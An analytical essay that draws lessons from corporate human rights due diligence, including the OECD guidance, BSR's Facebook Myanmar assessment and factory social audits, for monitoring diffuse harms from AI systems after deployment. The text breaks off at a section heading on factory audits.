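# Lessons from corporate human rights due diligence for monitoring AI systems after deployment

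## Human rights due diligence and the problem of diffuse harm

Human rights due diligence is a company's continuing process of finding, preventing, tracking and accounting for the harm it does to people's rights, directly or through its business partners. Unlike legal and financial due diligence, which covers risks to the company, it covers risks to other people. Companies first applied it to the factories, farms and mines in their supply chains. Since February 2026 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy states, has recommended the same process to companies that build or use artificial intelligence.

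Human rights due diligence works only on harms that somebody finds, and diffuse harm is especially hard to find. It is spread over many people, and is small or hard to recognise in each case but serious in total. Companies have looked for harm in their supply chains for about thirty years, through codes of conduct, inspections and complaint lines, and recently under legal requirements. That record is the closest precedent for finding diffuse harm from AI systems already in use.

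### From company codes to the UN Guiding Principles

Governments first tried to regulate multinational companies by agreement among states. In the 1970s, the United Nations began drafting a code of conduct for them, and some 22 developing countries passed their own controls. According to Jenkins (2001), *Codes of Conduct*, the effort failed in the 1980s, when the same governments turned to attracting foreign investment, and states never agreed on the UN code. Companies wrote voluntary codes instead. The jeans maker Levi Strauss issued labour terms for its contractors in 1992 according to Jenkins, or in 1991 according to Reuters Events' *The jeans icon Levi Strauss is also a pioneer*. Nike first sent a code to its manufacturers in 1992 (Hartman and Werhane, *Nike, Inc*), and European retailers followed by the mid-1990s.

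Companies usually adopted codes of conduct after a scandal. The American Prospect's *Starbucks Solution* (2001) describes how Wal-Mart adopted a code for contractors after the NBC programme Dateline filmed children working for its garment suppliers in Bangladesh, and how a "toycott" of Chinese-made toys led Toys "R" Us to forswear child labour. Publicity also shaped what the codes covered. In a 1978 survey that Jenkins cites, taken after a run of bribery revelations, more than half of 174 company codes dealt with questionable payments. In the OECD's later inventory of 246 codes, 23 per cent mentioned bribery and 60 per cent labour standards. Jenkins concluded that codes cluster in industries that depend on their brands, and on the issues companies least want the public to associate with them. Harms that could not be filmed were unlikely to be included, and few codes provided for independent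 monitoring.

Meanwhile an expert body under the UN Commission on Human Rights drafted Norms that would have bound companies directly to the same range of duties that states accept by treaty. Businesses and human rights groups quarrelled bitterly over the draft, few governments supported it, and the Commission declined to act on it. Instead, in 2005, the Commission asked the Secretary-General to appoint a Special Representative on business and human rights, and the post went to John Ruggie, a political scientist at Harvard. Ruggie (2011) writes in his final report, *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, that the work began cautiously, with a two-year term meant mainly to clarify which standards already existed.

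In 2008 Ruggie made a single recommendation, that the Human Rights Council (the Commission's successor) support a framework called "Protect, Respect and Remedy". Under it, states have a duty to protect people from abuse by companies, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, and victims need better access to remedy. The Council welcomed the framework unanimously and asked for practical detail. Ruggie's team held 47 consultations, and ten companies tested the due diligence provisions internally. The Council endorsed the resulting 31 Guiding Principles on 16 June 2011. Backer (2024) quotes Ruggie's later recollection that he had proposed the verb "endorse", though the UN had never used it for a text that governments did not negotiate.

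The Principles create no new duties in international law and, as the United Nations acknowledges, do not bind anyone by themselves. They carry weight because governments, companies and campaigners who had fought over the Norms accepted the same description of what a responsible company does. Several governments have since written parts of that description into due diligence laws.

### The six steps

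The OECD (2018) turned the Principles into a six-step procedure for companies of every kind, in guidance that its members adopted on 31 May 2018.

1. Embed responsible conduct in policy and management. Senior managers adopt a public policy, give particular staff responsibility for it, and write the same expectations into contracts with business partners.
2. Identify and assess harms, both actual and potential. The company scans its whole business for the areas of greatest risk and then studies those in depth. One tool for this is the human rights impact assessment, a bounded study, at one point in time, of how a project, product or market presence affects people's rights.
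3. Stop, prevent or mitigate them. The company ends what it is doing wrong itself and presses its partners over what they are doing.
4. Track whether the measures worked, using figures as well as the views of affected people, meaning everyone whose rights the company's activity touches, including people who never use its product.
5. Communicate what the company found and did, above all to the people concerned.
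6. Provide remedy, or cooperate in it. Remedy is whatever puts a harm right for those who suffered it, such as compensation, reinstatement, correction or apology. Often it begins with a grievance mechanism, any channel through which affected people can complain, for which the Principles set their own quality criteria.

The steps run at the same time and repeat. Ruggie wanted companies to reassess before each new activity, before major changes such as a product launch, when conditions around them change, and periodically for as long as the activity lasts. Even so, a company cannot mitigate, report or remedy a harm it has not identified. The main built-in correction is the tracking step, in which the OECD tells companies building or using AI to look for harms that earlier rounds missed.

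### Involvement and severity

A company's responsibilities depend on how it is involved in a harm. If its own activity causes the harm, it must stop and provide remedy. It contributes to a harm when its conduct combines with someone else's to produce it, or when it facilitates the harm or gives another party a reason to do it; the OECD excludes trivial contributions. It must then end its own part, help remedy that part, and use its leverage, meaning its power to change the other party's behaviour, to reduce any remaining harm. A company is directly linked to a harm when a business partner causes it and the company is connected to it only through its own products, services or operations. It must then use its leverage, or try to gain some, but Ruggie did not require it to provide remedy.

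The OECD illustrates this with invented AI companies. One causes harm when it trains a generative model on its users' private data without properly telling them and the model leaks the data. Another sells software that reads workers' emails and camera footage and flags hostility to management. A warehouse operator that has already been fined for union busting buys the software and uses it to pick out organisers for dismissal. The seller contributes to the harm because the product's design and the customer's record both pointed towards abuse. If the seller instead supplies the software to a university for a productivity study, and the university then spies on its own staff, the seller does not contribute because the seller had no warning. A third company buys labelled images of skin cancer from a firm whose workers suffer psychologically from viewing them. It is directly linked to their suffering,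 and may come to contribute to it if it keeps buying and does nothing.

Responsibility in these cases depends largely on foreseeability, which gives a developer, the company that builds an AI system or model, an incentive not to look for harm. The longer people use a system, the more its developer learns about its effects, and that knowledge increases its responsibility. A developer that does not look stays, for a while, in the position of the seller who had no warning. The OECD partly addresses this problem by counting what a company could reasonably have foreseen as well as what it knew. That standard is easy to apply to a customer with a criminal record but harder to apply to a slight statistical bias that only a deliberate study would have revealed.

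When a company cannot address every harm at once, it ranks them by severity. Ruggie named three tests: scale, or how grave the harm is; scope, or how many people it reaches; and "irremediable character", or how fully victims can be restored to their earlier position. The OECD also considers likelihood. Among its AI examples, a system that helps set prison sentences scores high on scale, biased recommendations that end welfare payments to thousands of families score high on scope, and a chatbot that tells a user to harm themselves causes damage that may be irreversible. Severity is relative to the company's other harms. If a company faces one rare but grave risk and one common but slight risk, the OECD expects it to monitor both and respond to whichever it considers more significant at the time.

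### Diffuse harm beside acute harm

An acute harm, the opposite of a diffuse one, is a grave injury to identifiable people in a single event. Factories and AI systems can each cause both kinds.

| Harm | Gravity for one person | Reach | Can anyone undo it? | How it comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory building collapses | Death or maiming | The people inside | No | At once, to everybody |
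| Chronic unpaid overtime | A small loss, repeated | Whole workforces | Largely, if time records survive | Through pay and time records, or workers who speak up |
| Chatbot gives a dangerous instruction | Possibly death | One user at a time | Often not | Through a transcript, a family, a reporter |
| Hiring tool slightly disfavours a group | A lost interview | Everyone in the group who applies | Rarely, since the job has gone | Only by comparing many applicants |

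If 2,000 workers in one factory each work an extra half hour unpaid on 300 days a year, together they lose 300,000 hours' pay, though one worker's loss on one evening is hardly worth a quarrel with a supervisor. The scope of such a harm should raise its ranking, but a company does not know the scope until it has counted. The gravity of a death, by contrast, is obvious without counting. A company that applies the severity tests in good faith to the harms it knows about will therefore still lean towards the acute ones.

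Bias in the hiring tool can be detected only by comparing pass rates across many applicants. If the tool passes 30 per cent of applicants from one group and 27 per cent of equally qualified applicants from another, 73 of every hundred people in the second group fail, including 70 who would have failed without the bias. The other three lose an interview because of it, but neither they nor the employer can tell who they are. Among a million applicants from that group, 30,000 would lose interviews this way. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, a tester needs about 3,500 applicants from each group for a four-in-five chance of detecting the gap, at the customary 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. With 300 from each group, the chance drops to about one in eight.

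The factory comparison holds for the arithmetic, but the tool's harm is harder for its victims to notice. A worker on unpaid overtime knows when she went home, while a rejected applicant may not know that software scored her and cannot see how it scored anyone else. Complaints are therefore a weaker signal for the tool than for the factory. However, the tool's harm is potentially easier for the company to measure, because the company can record every decision, whereas an overtime inspector depends on time sheets that a manager may have falsified.

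### Why testing before release is not enough

Post-deployment monitoring means collecting and acting on evidence about an AI system's effects while it is in use. Because developers also test systems before release, it is reasonable to ask why thorough testing would not be enough.

If a chatbot gives a dangerous instruction once in a million conversations, testers who run 10,000 conversations before release have a 99 per cent chance of never seeing it. A service that handles ten million conversations a day will produce it about ten times daily. With enough money and automation, testers can narrow this gap by simulating millions of users, but they are much less able to simulate the setting in which a system is used. Harm often depends on the deployer, the company that uses the system in a product, service or decision, and on who its applicants or customers are, what staff do with the output,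 and what other software runs alongside it. The OECD notes that two AI systems, each harmless alone, can do damage when they interact. Simulated job applicants reflect the tester's assumptions about who applies, and those assumptions may be the source of the system's bias.

AI systems also change after release as developers update them, deployers adapt them, and the data they receive drifts away from their training data. Ruggie gave the same reason for making corporate due diligence continuous, since risks change as a company's operations and surroundings do.

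Monitoring has the opposite weakness, because it detects some harms only after someone has suffered them. If a test could show that a chatbot gives lethal advice, it would be better to learn this from the test than from monitoring. The OECD suggests gradual release, a sensible compromise in which a company widens access as evidence accumulates. It also recommends channels through which users and others can report problems, support for outside researchers, and measurement of performance in the field. Where severe harm is occurring or imminent, it tells companies to halt development and deployment until they can manage the risk. That instruction fits the chatbot better than the hiring tool, because the harm from a biased ranking may never look imminent, and the OECD lets each company set its own thresholds for low, medium and high risk.

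### The OECD's 2026 guidance on AI

The OECD published its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* on 19 February 2026 (Petterson, *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*). According to the OECD's announcement, all OECD members, 17 partner governments and the EU back it. The guidance applies the six steps to three groups of companies. The first group supplies data, labelling, code, computing power or money. The second designs, builds, releases, operates and monitors AI systems. The third consists of companies that use the systems in their own business, such as banks, manufacturers and shops. Most firms in the third group are deployers in the ordinary sense, but the OECD uses "deploying" to mean releasing a system and so puts it in the second group. A company can belong to several groups, and most of the practical examples concern the second.

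The guidance is voluntary, like the OECD's wider standards for multinationals, and the OECD warns companies not to treat it as a blueprint for legal compliance. The OECD says the guidance covers stakeholder engagement and remediation more fully than the many existing frameworks for managing AI risk. Both are established practices in supply-chain due diligence, and both matter for diffuse harm, because affected people hold part of the evidence and a company that never plans for remedy has little reason to find out who is owed one. But the OECD concedes that a very large company with hundreds of AI systems may find it impossible to engage people at every stage of each system, and that engagement on a specific product may be practical only in high-risk contexts.

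Due diligence in the clothing industry is also an imperfect model for AI because the commercial relationship is reversed. A clothing brand or retailer pays its suppliers and can threaten to take its orders elsewhere. An AI developer is the seller, so its influence over a deployer depends on what it can withhold after the sale, and the OECD suggests customer support, updates and running servers. That influence weakens once anyone can download the model and run it independently. Deployers may also struggle to influence developers, because only a handful of companies make general-purpose models and a dissatisfied customer may have nowhere else to go.

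Critics have focused on what the guidance leaves out. OECD Watch, which represents civil society groups before the OECD, campaigned for the guidance and calls it useful, but faults it for not listing, with examples, the range of harms that AI does to human rights, workers, the environment and society. It also objects that the OECD leaves out governments as users and possible misusers of AI. Petterson reports that the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD made a similar complaint about what the OECD itself calls its "risk-agnostic" approach. The OECD chose not to fix a list so that the guidance would stay "evergreen" as understanding of AI risks develops, and it expects each company to identify its own priorities.

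The criticism is a little too strong if it means that the text mentions no harms. Its box of high-risk uses includes software that sorts CVs, and its severity examples include the cancelled welfare payments. But these are illustrations, and a company may ignore any of them. The OECD is right that a list of AI harms would date quickly, though it could revise one, as it revised its guidelines for multinationals in 2023. Leaving the choice to companies carries the larger risk, judging by the codes of the 1990s, when companies chose their own subjects and mostly picked the ones that had embarrassed them. The OECD has promised an online tool with worked use cases for later in 2026, and OECD Watch says it will press for cases on the leading risks. A case on biased hiring would be more useful than one on dangerous chatbot answers, which reporters and bereaved families will bring to a company's attention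 anyway.

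## Impact assessments: what they find and when they arrive

Companies often begin the OECD's second step, identifying harm, with a human rights impact assessment. Clothing, mining and other companies commissioned these assessments before the Guiding Principles existed. The method resembles an environmental impact assessment. The main difference is that the assessor compares the company's effects with rights that states have written into treaties, which limits how far a benefit to one group can excuse a harm to another. Ruggie told companies to assess their impact but let them choose the method.

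The assessment of Facebook in Myanmar is especially useful for thinking about AI because machine learning helped choose what each Facebook user saw, and because Facebook published the full report. BSR (Business for Social Responsibility), a non-profit that advises companies, carried out the assessment. Its *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) describes the method in enough detail to follow from start to finish.

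### From scope to publication

An assessor first decides what to study. BSR studied Facebook's presence across the whole country, which consisted of four products and about 20 million users, with no local staff or offices. It drew up its list of possible harms starting from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the main human rights and labour treaties, so Facebook could not limit the study to subjects that had already drawn criticism. BSR did not set out to investigate violations, audit the company, or judge how well Facebook carried out its own policies.

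The next step is the baseline, which describes the country or setting so that the assessor can judge what the company might make worse. In 2009 less than 1 per cent of people in Myanmar had a smartphone or home internet. By January 2018 Facebook had as many users there as the internet did. Most phones came with Facebook installed. Shop owners often set up customers' accounts, and some later used the login details for extortion. A telecommunications law allowed up to three years in prison for "defaming" or "disturbing" anyone over a network, and the government increasingly used it against journalists. BSR relied heavily on published reports by Freedom House, Human Rights Watch, the US State Department and UN bodies, and drew its seven priority themes from them. Using published reports saves time, but a harm that no organisation has reported is unlikely to become a theme.

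Interviews can partly correct for this. BSR consulted around 60 people on two visits, holding meetings managed by Facebook on one and working independently on the other. They included human rights defenders, digital rights activists, local and international charities, start-ups, officials and foreign investors. They described some diffuse harms and user habits that Facebook could hardly have seen from California. People stole or doctored women's photographs and posted them to pornographic groups with the women's contact details. Most users copied and pasted posts instead of pressing "share". Activists, women and minorities were censoring themselves, which leaves no posts to count.

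Sixty interviews cannot show how common any of this was. If one person in a thousand has suffered a particular harm, a random sample of 60 people has only about a 6 per cent chance of including a victim. If one in a hundred has, the chance is still only 45 per cent. BSR did not choose its interviewees at random, and an activist who hears from hundreds of victims can tell an interviewer more than many randomly chosen people could. But activists hear only about harms that victims recognise. An interviewer could learn that strangers were harassing women online, but not that a ranking formula showed some users slightly more hostile posts than others.

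BSR then ranked the harms on six factors: Ruggie's three severity tests (scale, scope and remediability), the likelihood of the harm over the next five years, how closely Facebook was connected to it, and how much leverage Facebook had. Harms spread across many people should rank higher on scope, but for six of its seven priorities BSR started from the same figure, the 20 million users, and then noted that some groups were at greater risk. The ranking therefore depended mostly on how grave each harm was. BSR put threats to life and safety first, and judged the consequences of wrongly deleted posts "not severe" by comparison. That order was surely right for Myanmar in 2018, but anyone would have chosen it without a study, and the ranking gave Facebook no estimate of how many people each harm had reached.

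The assessor's last task is to recommend action. BSR's recommendations included a company-wide human rights policy, a team that knew Myanmar, a stricter rule on misinformation that might lead to violence, the publication of enforcement figures for the country, and a plan for the 2020 elections. Facebook paid for the work, commented on it before BSR finalised the report, and decided whether to publish it, though BSR kept editorial control.

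### Six years of warnings

BSR reported that civil society organisations had been raising concerns with Facebook since 2012. *Human Rights Impact Assessments for AI* (Latonero and Agarwal, 2021) describes how leaders of these organisations travelled to the company's Californian headquarters several times between 2015 and 2017. They showed officials how people were using Facebook to foment violence, and compared this with the radio broadcasts that incited killings during the Rwandan genocide. The founder of Phandeeyar, a technology hub in Yangon, said that it "couldn't have been presented to them more clearly".

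The main targets were the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Rakhine State whom successive governments had denied citizenship. Officials, soldiers and some prominent Buddhist monks spread invented stories about them on Facebook. The government posted photographs of dead children and falsely blamed the Rohingya for the deaths. In 2016 and 2017 the military drove more than 650,000 Rohingya out of the country by burning villages, killing and raping. A UN Human Rights Council fact-finding mission later recommended that Myanmar's military face prosecution for genocide.

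Latonero and Agarwal write that Facebook commissioned the assessment after UN investigators had found that genocide took place. The dates do not support this.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| From 2012 | Civil society organisations raise concerns with Facebook |
| 2015 to 2017 | Their leaders visit Facebook's headquarters several times |
| 2016 and 2017 | The military expels the Rohingya from Rakhine |
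| 5 April 2018 | Civil society groups write an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive |
| May 2018 | BSR starts work |
| August 2018 | The UN mission's report appears in an advance version; Facebook bans 20 people and organisations, including the army's commander-in-chief |
| September 2018 | The mission issues its detailed findings, dated the 17th; BSR finishes its assessment |
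| October 2018 | Date on BSR's report |
| 5 November 2018 | Facebook publishes the report |

Facebook must have commissioned the study by May 2018, about three months before the mission's report appeared. This was after the expulsions and six years of warnings, and probably within weeks of the open letter. (Latonero and Agarwal's text dates the letter to April 2019, but their footnote gives the correct year, 2018.) One of BSR's interviewees thought that Facebook began to act only once the letter attracted attention. The correction makes Facebook look slightly better, since the company did not wait for the UN mission's findings, but it does not weaken Latonero and Agarwal's larger complaint that an assessment in 2018 came far too late for the Rohingya.

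An earlier study might have helped. The UN mission recommended that social media companies carry out in-depth assessments before entering any new market, especially one with volatile ethnic or religious tensions. Latonero and Agarwal argue that a baseline study before Facebook took hold in Myanmar would have revealed the country's repressive laws, weak press and treatment of the Rohingya, all of which were well documented. They concede that a baseline study cannot predict what a technology will do to a society, but say it can identify a country as a "hot spot" where the company should slow down.

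For an online service, however, "before entry" is hard to pin down. A clothing brand knows when it will sign its first factory contract in a country, and can delay signing until an assessor has reported. Facebook opened no office in Myanmar, and gained users there without having to decide to enter the country, once the government liberalised telecommunications in 2013 and phones became cheap. A company in this position needs a different trigger for an assessment, such as a number of users in one country or the first credible warning from people who live there. Either would have prompted a study of Myanmar years before 2018. AI developers have the same difficulty, because people in countries the company has never considered can start using a chatbot on the day it launches.

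### What BSR left out

Latonero and Agarwal's main criticism is that BSR did not assess how the product itself worked. Facebook's News Feed ranked posts for each user, reportedly with machine learning, and favoured those most likely to get likes, comments and shares and to keep users on the site. Ranking of that kind can amplify sensational falsehoods. BSR did not ask what the ranking did with anti-Rohingya posts, or whether users saw more of them than they would have in a plain chronological list, as an assessor would have done to find out whether Facebook had made hatred in Myanmar worse.

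The criticism is fair, but Latonero and Agarwal slightly overstate it when they write that BSR did not discuss the feed's role at all. BSR described the feed as algorithmically ranked, passed on a suggestion that Facebook should "break the echo chamber" by promoting more varied posts, and recommended that the company use its own data to study how hate speech spread. But it left the question of how hate speech spread to future research, and it discussed AI almost entirely as a way to catch bad posts. Only Facebook had the data to answer that question, and BSR had no remit to test the company's systems.

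Their second criticism is that BSR gave too little attention to the Rohingya, whose persecution, they argue, should have been the starting point of any assessment in Myanmar. BSR mentioned the Rohingya in passing, for example as one of the minorities without citizenship, but did not name them in its analysis of discrimination. Latonero and Agarwal also argue that BSR overemphasised Myanmar's society and politics as the reason people abused the platform, and so shifted responsibility away from the company's product and business model.

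BSR therefore concluded that Facebook was only "directly linked" to hate speech, through users who broke its rules. BSR did say that Facebook contributed to violations of free expression when it deleted legitimate posts by mistake, although Latonero and Agarwal report that BSR found no contribution to any harm. Strangely, BSR held Facebook more responsible for removing too much than for what its ranking promoted. Since a direct link alone does not oblige a company to provide remedy, BSR recommended only that Facebook help tell victims of the violence about remedies available elsewhere.

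Ruggie disagreed. Latonero and Agarwal quote a talk he gave ten days after Facebook published the report, in which he accepted that a company might get even a grave case wrong once or twice without contributing to the harm. Persistent refusal to change, he said, "makes the attribution of 'contribution' inescapable". His reading seems better, because Facebook had received specific warnings for years, so the harm clearly meets the OECD's test of what a company could reasonably have foreseen.

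BSR defended its choice to look forward in *Our Human Rights Impact Assessment of Facebook in Myanmar*, a statement released with the report. BSR said that international bodies, campaigners and the press had already documented what went wrong, and that it did not want to repeat them. This reasonably answers the complaint about the Rohingya, whose history other investigators had told at length, but not the complaint about the News Feed, because nobody outside Facebook knew what the ranking had done in Myanmar. Looking forward also weakened the study as a basis for remedy, since BSR described past harms only in broad categories and kept the detail for future risks.

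Warofka (2018), a Facebook product policy manager, replied for the company in *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*. Warofka agreed that before 2018 Facebook had not done enough to stop people using the platform to incite violence, but stressed BSR's view that Facebook alone could not fix the country's problems. By then, Facebook had hired 99 reviewers who were native speakers of Myanmar's languages. It had also begun to limit the reach of violent and dehumanising comments while reviewers checked them, and planned to do the same to sensational posts. Latonero and Agarwal see no sign in this reply that the company had re-examined its algorithms. Facebook was plainly adjusting what its feed promoted, but it did not publish any study of what the feed had promoted before.

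Warofka also reported that in the third quarter of 2018 Facebook acted on about 64,000 pieces of hate speech in Myanmar, and that it had found 63 per cent of them before any user complained, up from 13 per cent in late 2017. Detection had improved, but these figures do not show how much hate speech remained. Facebook would have caught four in five hateful items if people posted 80,000 that quarter, but only about 3 per cent if they posted two million, and the 63 per cent figure would be the same in both cases. BSR had asked for country figures that included prevalence (the share of a population, or of a system's uses, in which a harm occurs), but Warofka gave no prevalence figure.

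### Why a single study suits AI badly

Facebook's approach in Myanmar changed while BSR was studying it. In July 2018 the company rewrote its global policy on misinformation that could cause violence. In August it banned the military leaders, and BSR then had to advise delaying one of its chief recommendations, basing a team in the country, because the army might retaliate. BSR knew its findings would become outdated and told Facebook to review them whenever the country or the product changed materially. Facebook then commissioned assessments for Sri Lanka, Indonesia and Cambodia, and its parent company, now called Meta, later commissioned a review of its conduct in Israel and Palestine. Each assessment covered a particular place or period, while Facebook's ranking system kept changing.

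Latonero and Agarwal object to one-off impact assessments, whether done before or after launch. A later assessment can establish what happened and support remedy, but it cannot protect anyone before it is done. An earlier one may reach managers while they can still cancel the product, but it has the same limits as any pre-release test. Once the company has built the system into its business and customers have built it into their routines, big changes become expensive. Latonero and Agarwal therefore want a baseline followed by repeated assessments at each stage of the system's life, done by computer scientists and human rights specialists together. They also want assessors to compare combinations of characteristics, since a system that treats two ethnic groups equally on average may still treat the children of one group worse.

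AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, make the timing problem worse. Yang (2026), in *Evolving Human Rights Due Diligence and Impact Assessments*, reports on a discussion among members of the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of companies, campaigners and others concerned with privacy and free expression. Marlena Wisniak of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law explained that agents draw inferences, share data between services and hand work to other agents. They also change after an assessment, as they accumulate memory, gain access to new tools and take on new uses. The Center concludes that due diligence has to continue throughout a system's life.

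Suppose an employer buys an AI agent to arrange meetings. An assessor studies it in January, when it can read calendars and forgets each request after completing it, and reasonably finds little risk. In March the developer adds a memory. In June the employer connects the agent to staff email, and in September a manager starts asking it which employees seem unhappy. No single change obviously called for a new assessment, but the employer now has a surveillance system that was assessed only as a scheduling tool.

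Memory also creates a diffuse harm. Yang cites research in which language models inferred the location, income and sex of Reddit users from anonymised profiles, with up to 85 per cent accuracy. An agent that remembers can combine details like these into a profile over months, and someone who agreed at the start to share a calendar has not agreed to that. The person may never learn that the profile exists, and so may never complain. Wisniak advises assessing particular uses in particular sectors, beginning with policing and immigration enforcement, where the most autonomous systems tend to be used on people with the least power to object. There are so many uses to cover that some order of priority is unavoidable, but this one would leave the meeting agent near the bottom of the list for a long time.

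Much of the responsibility for reassessment falls on deployers, because a developer cannot know that a customer has connected its agent to the staff email. In 2018 David Kaye, then the UN's expert on freedom of expression, recommended that companies assess an AI system before they buy it as well as before they build it. In May 2025 the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights reported on a neglected group, the governments and businesses that buy and use AI but do not develop it. It described gaps in current practice and "emerging positive examples", a phrase that suggests the good practice is recent. The EU already requires certain deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. However, an assessment at purchase, like one at launch, can miss later changes in how the system is used, and the employer with the meeting agent would have passed it.

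The office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights has gone further on timing by recommending that states assess AI continuously, according to a summary by the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*. The office also recommends that states look for group-based and cumulative harms, including the combined effects of several agents. This comes close to describing diffuse harm, but states would need a method that takes few enough resources to repeat.

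### Scoring a model's outputs

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have tried to supply part of one, and two of them presented their work in the discussion that Yang describes. In *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI*, Raman, Chabot and Popken (2025) turn the severity tests of the Guiding Principles into measurements of a model's output. Their method has three stages.

1. Choose a use, and within it the task through which the model could plausibly harm someone's rights.
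2. Design metrics. The rate of bad outputs stands for likelihood, a grading of how bad they are stands for scale, and differences between social groups help to capture scope.
3. Interpret the numbers as a level of risk to each right. Remediability enters only here, as a matter of judgement, because whether anyone can undo a harm depends on the organisation using the model.

Raman and colleagues tried it on political journalism, where newsrooms already use language models to write headlines and many people read only the headline. The test case was Donald Trump's false claim, in the September 2024 presidential debate, that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating residents' pets. The researchers collected coverage from 14 news organisations of differing politics and had five models write headlines for it, using 12 versions of the instruction. They sorted the headlines by whether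 they called the claim false, hinted that it was false, or left it uncorrected.

Overall, 53.3 per cent of the headlines corrected the claim outright, 28.2 per cent did so by implication and 18.5 per cent not at all. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did best, with 13.8 per cent uncorrected, and LLaMA 4 Maverick worst, with 24.8 per cent. Claude's uncorrected headlines mentioned the ethnicity of the people under attack 72.8 per cent of the time, compared with 51.9 per cent for GPT-4o, so the researchers conclude that Claude fails less often but more harmfully. The conclusion about harm needs care, because news readers are affected by the share of all headlines that fail in this way, and the two models may not differ on that. About 10 in every 100 of Claude's headlines both left the claim uncorrected and mentioned ethnicity. GPT-4o's failure rate was between Claude's and LLaMA's, so its equivalent figure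 is between 7 and 13.

To assess harm to freedom of thought, Raman and colleagues measured whether a model's headline leaned further to one political side than the newspaper's own. Models significantly strengthened the original lean in 3.0 per cent of cases and reversed it in 0.2 per cent. The researchers nevertheless rated the likelihood of harm to this right as high, and to access to information, where the failure rate was 18.5 per cent, as medium. The high rating has some basis, because every model also mentioned ethnicity more often than the original headlines did. But no rule connects the percentages to the ratings, so another team could have reversed the two ratings.

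The measurement is rough. Two researchers labelled 120 headlines by hand, with good agreement, and a keyword method labelled the rest. The keyword method was wrong about one time in five when checked against the hand labels, which is roughly as often as it found a model failing to correct the claim. The test also covered only one news event, in English, in one country, and Raman and colleagues warn that the metrics will not transfer to medicine or law without substantial changes. They also warn that companies could use the scores for public relations, and that scoring cannot replace talking to the people affected.

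Even so, a developer could rerun the headline test overnight each time it updated a model, whereas BSR needed about five months to study Myanmar. The test also examines the product directly, which Latonero and Agarwal found missing in 2018. Its weakness is that somebody must already know which harm to score. BSR learned from its interviews that users in Myanmar copied and pasted posts, and a tester in California would have had no reason to measure that. Raman and colleagues also did not observe a newsroom, where an editor might have caught the bad headlines or picked them because they drew more clicks. A newspaper could find out which happens by scoring the headlines it prints each month against the ones its editors rejected.

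## Audits: which harms inspectors find and which they miss

In September 2012 a fire at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi, Pakistan, killed hundreds of workers. Locked emergency exits and barred windows trapped some of them. Weeks earlier, auditors had certified that the factory met SA8000, a standard for working conditions. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) points out that the exits and windows clearly violated the standard. Auditors had also inspected factories in Rana Plaza, the building in Bangladesh that collapsed the following year and killed 1,134 people.

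A social audit is an inspection of a workplace against a code of labour standards, usually by a private firm. Buyers, meaning brands and retailers, use these audits to check on their suppliers, the factories and farms that produce their goods. An impact assessment such as BSR's study of Myanmar takes months and covers one market once, whereas auditing firms visit thousands of factories a year and can return to them. This coverage should make audits better at finding diffuse harm, although the auditors in Karachi certified a factory with a locked fire exit, an acute danger that an inspector can discover by trying the door.

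### From order to report

The buyer usually decides whether a factory needs an audit and which code applies, and then either the buyer or the factory hires an auditing firm. *Obsessed with Audit Tools, Missing the Goal* (Human Rights Watch, 2022) draws on interviews with 20 current or former auditors and 23 people from suppliers and brands, and cites a study of a large manufacturer that supplied 70 brands. In nearly half the cases the brand made the factory pay for the audit, which cost between 645 and 3,700 dollars. A factory that picks its own auditor can shop around for a lenient one. The owner of one auditing firm in Asia described suppliers who complained that earlier auditors had been "very rigid" and offered 50 or 100 more audits to somebody more flexible.

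Auditors may come unannounced, on an agreed date, or at some point within a period known to the factory. Notice gives managers time to prepare, and consultants in several countries sell help with this. An auditing expert with decades of experience told Human Rights Watch that these consultants alter records, coach workers, clear blocked exits and have certain doors unlocked during the audit.

Most audit visits last one to three days. Auditors walk the floor with a checklist, look through payroll and personnel records, and interview workers. At the large auditing firm that Short and colleagues studied, the health and safety part of the checklist had 28 yes-or-no items. Eight concerned toilets and five concerned fire safety. Blocked or locked exits came under a separate heading for emergencies. A former representative of a European fashion brand said that the auditor had one or two days to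 cover everything from the environment to wages, and would probably see only what the managers brought.

Auditors normally interview workers at the factory. Only 10 per cent of 250 fashion brands surveyed in 2020 reported that their audits included off-site interviews. Some managers warn workers that after a bad result the factory will lose its orders and they will lose their jobs. Coached workers deny working overtime, so one freelance auditor in Thailand and Myanmar asks them whether they visited the pagoda on Sunday.

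At the end of an audit, the auditors discuss their findings with the managers and write a report. A supervisor at the auditing firm reviews it, and the client receives it with a corrective action plan, which lists what the factory should fix. The firm cannot make anyone carry out the plan. Supervisors and lead auditors can also keep findings out of the report. An auditor in Myanmar sent her supervisor a report with more than 20 findings and got it back with nine, because the brand wanted the factory to pass. Another auditor found that a factory in Thailand was giving workers pregnancy tests, and the lead auditor told him to put this in an email instead of the report. Auditing firms and buyers rarely publish the reports, so outsiders cannot tell what is missing.

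These stories come from people who chose to talk to a campaigning organisation, mostly under false names, and they do not show how often such things happen. Sarosh Kuruvilla, a professor of industrial relations at Cornell University, used data from a company. *Why do labor standards in global supply chains fail to improve?* (Riles 2021), a review of his book, reports that he found audits in certain countries unreliable more than half the time. "Unreliable" may cover careless audits as well as falsified ones. Kuruvilla also documented the Chinese consultants who coach factories through audits, and found that a supplier's audit scores did not predict how well it complied with the buyer's code.

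Audits miss some harms partly because thorough investigations are expensive. One expert contrasted the usual audit with an investigation of an Asian manufacturer that took 100 staff days, included interviews away from the factory, and found several thousand undocumented or irregular workers. Buyers seldom pay for that much work unless a scandal has reached the front pages or the United States is threatening an import ban.

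### What 805 factory audits found

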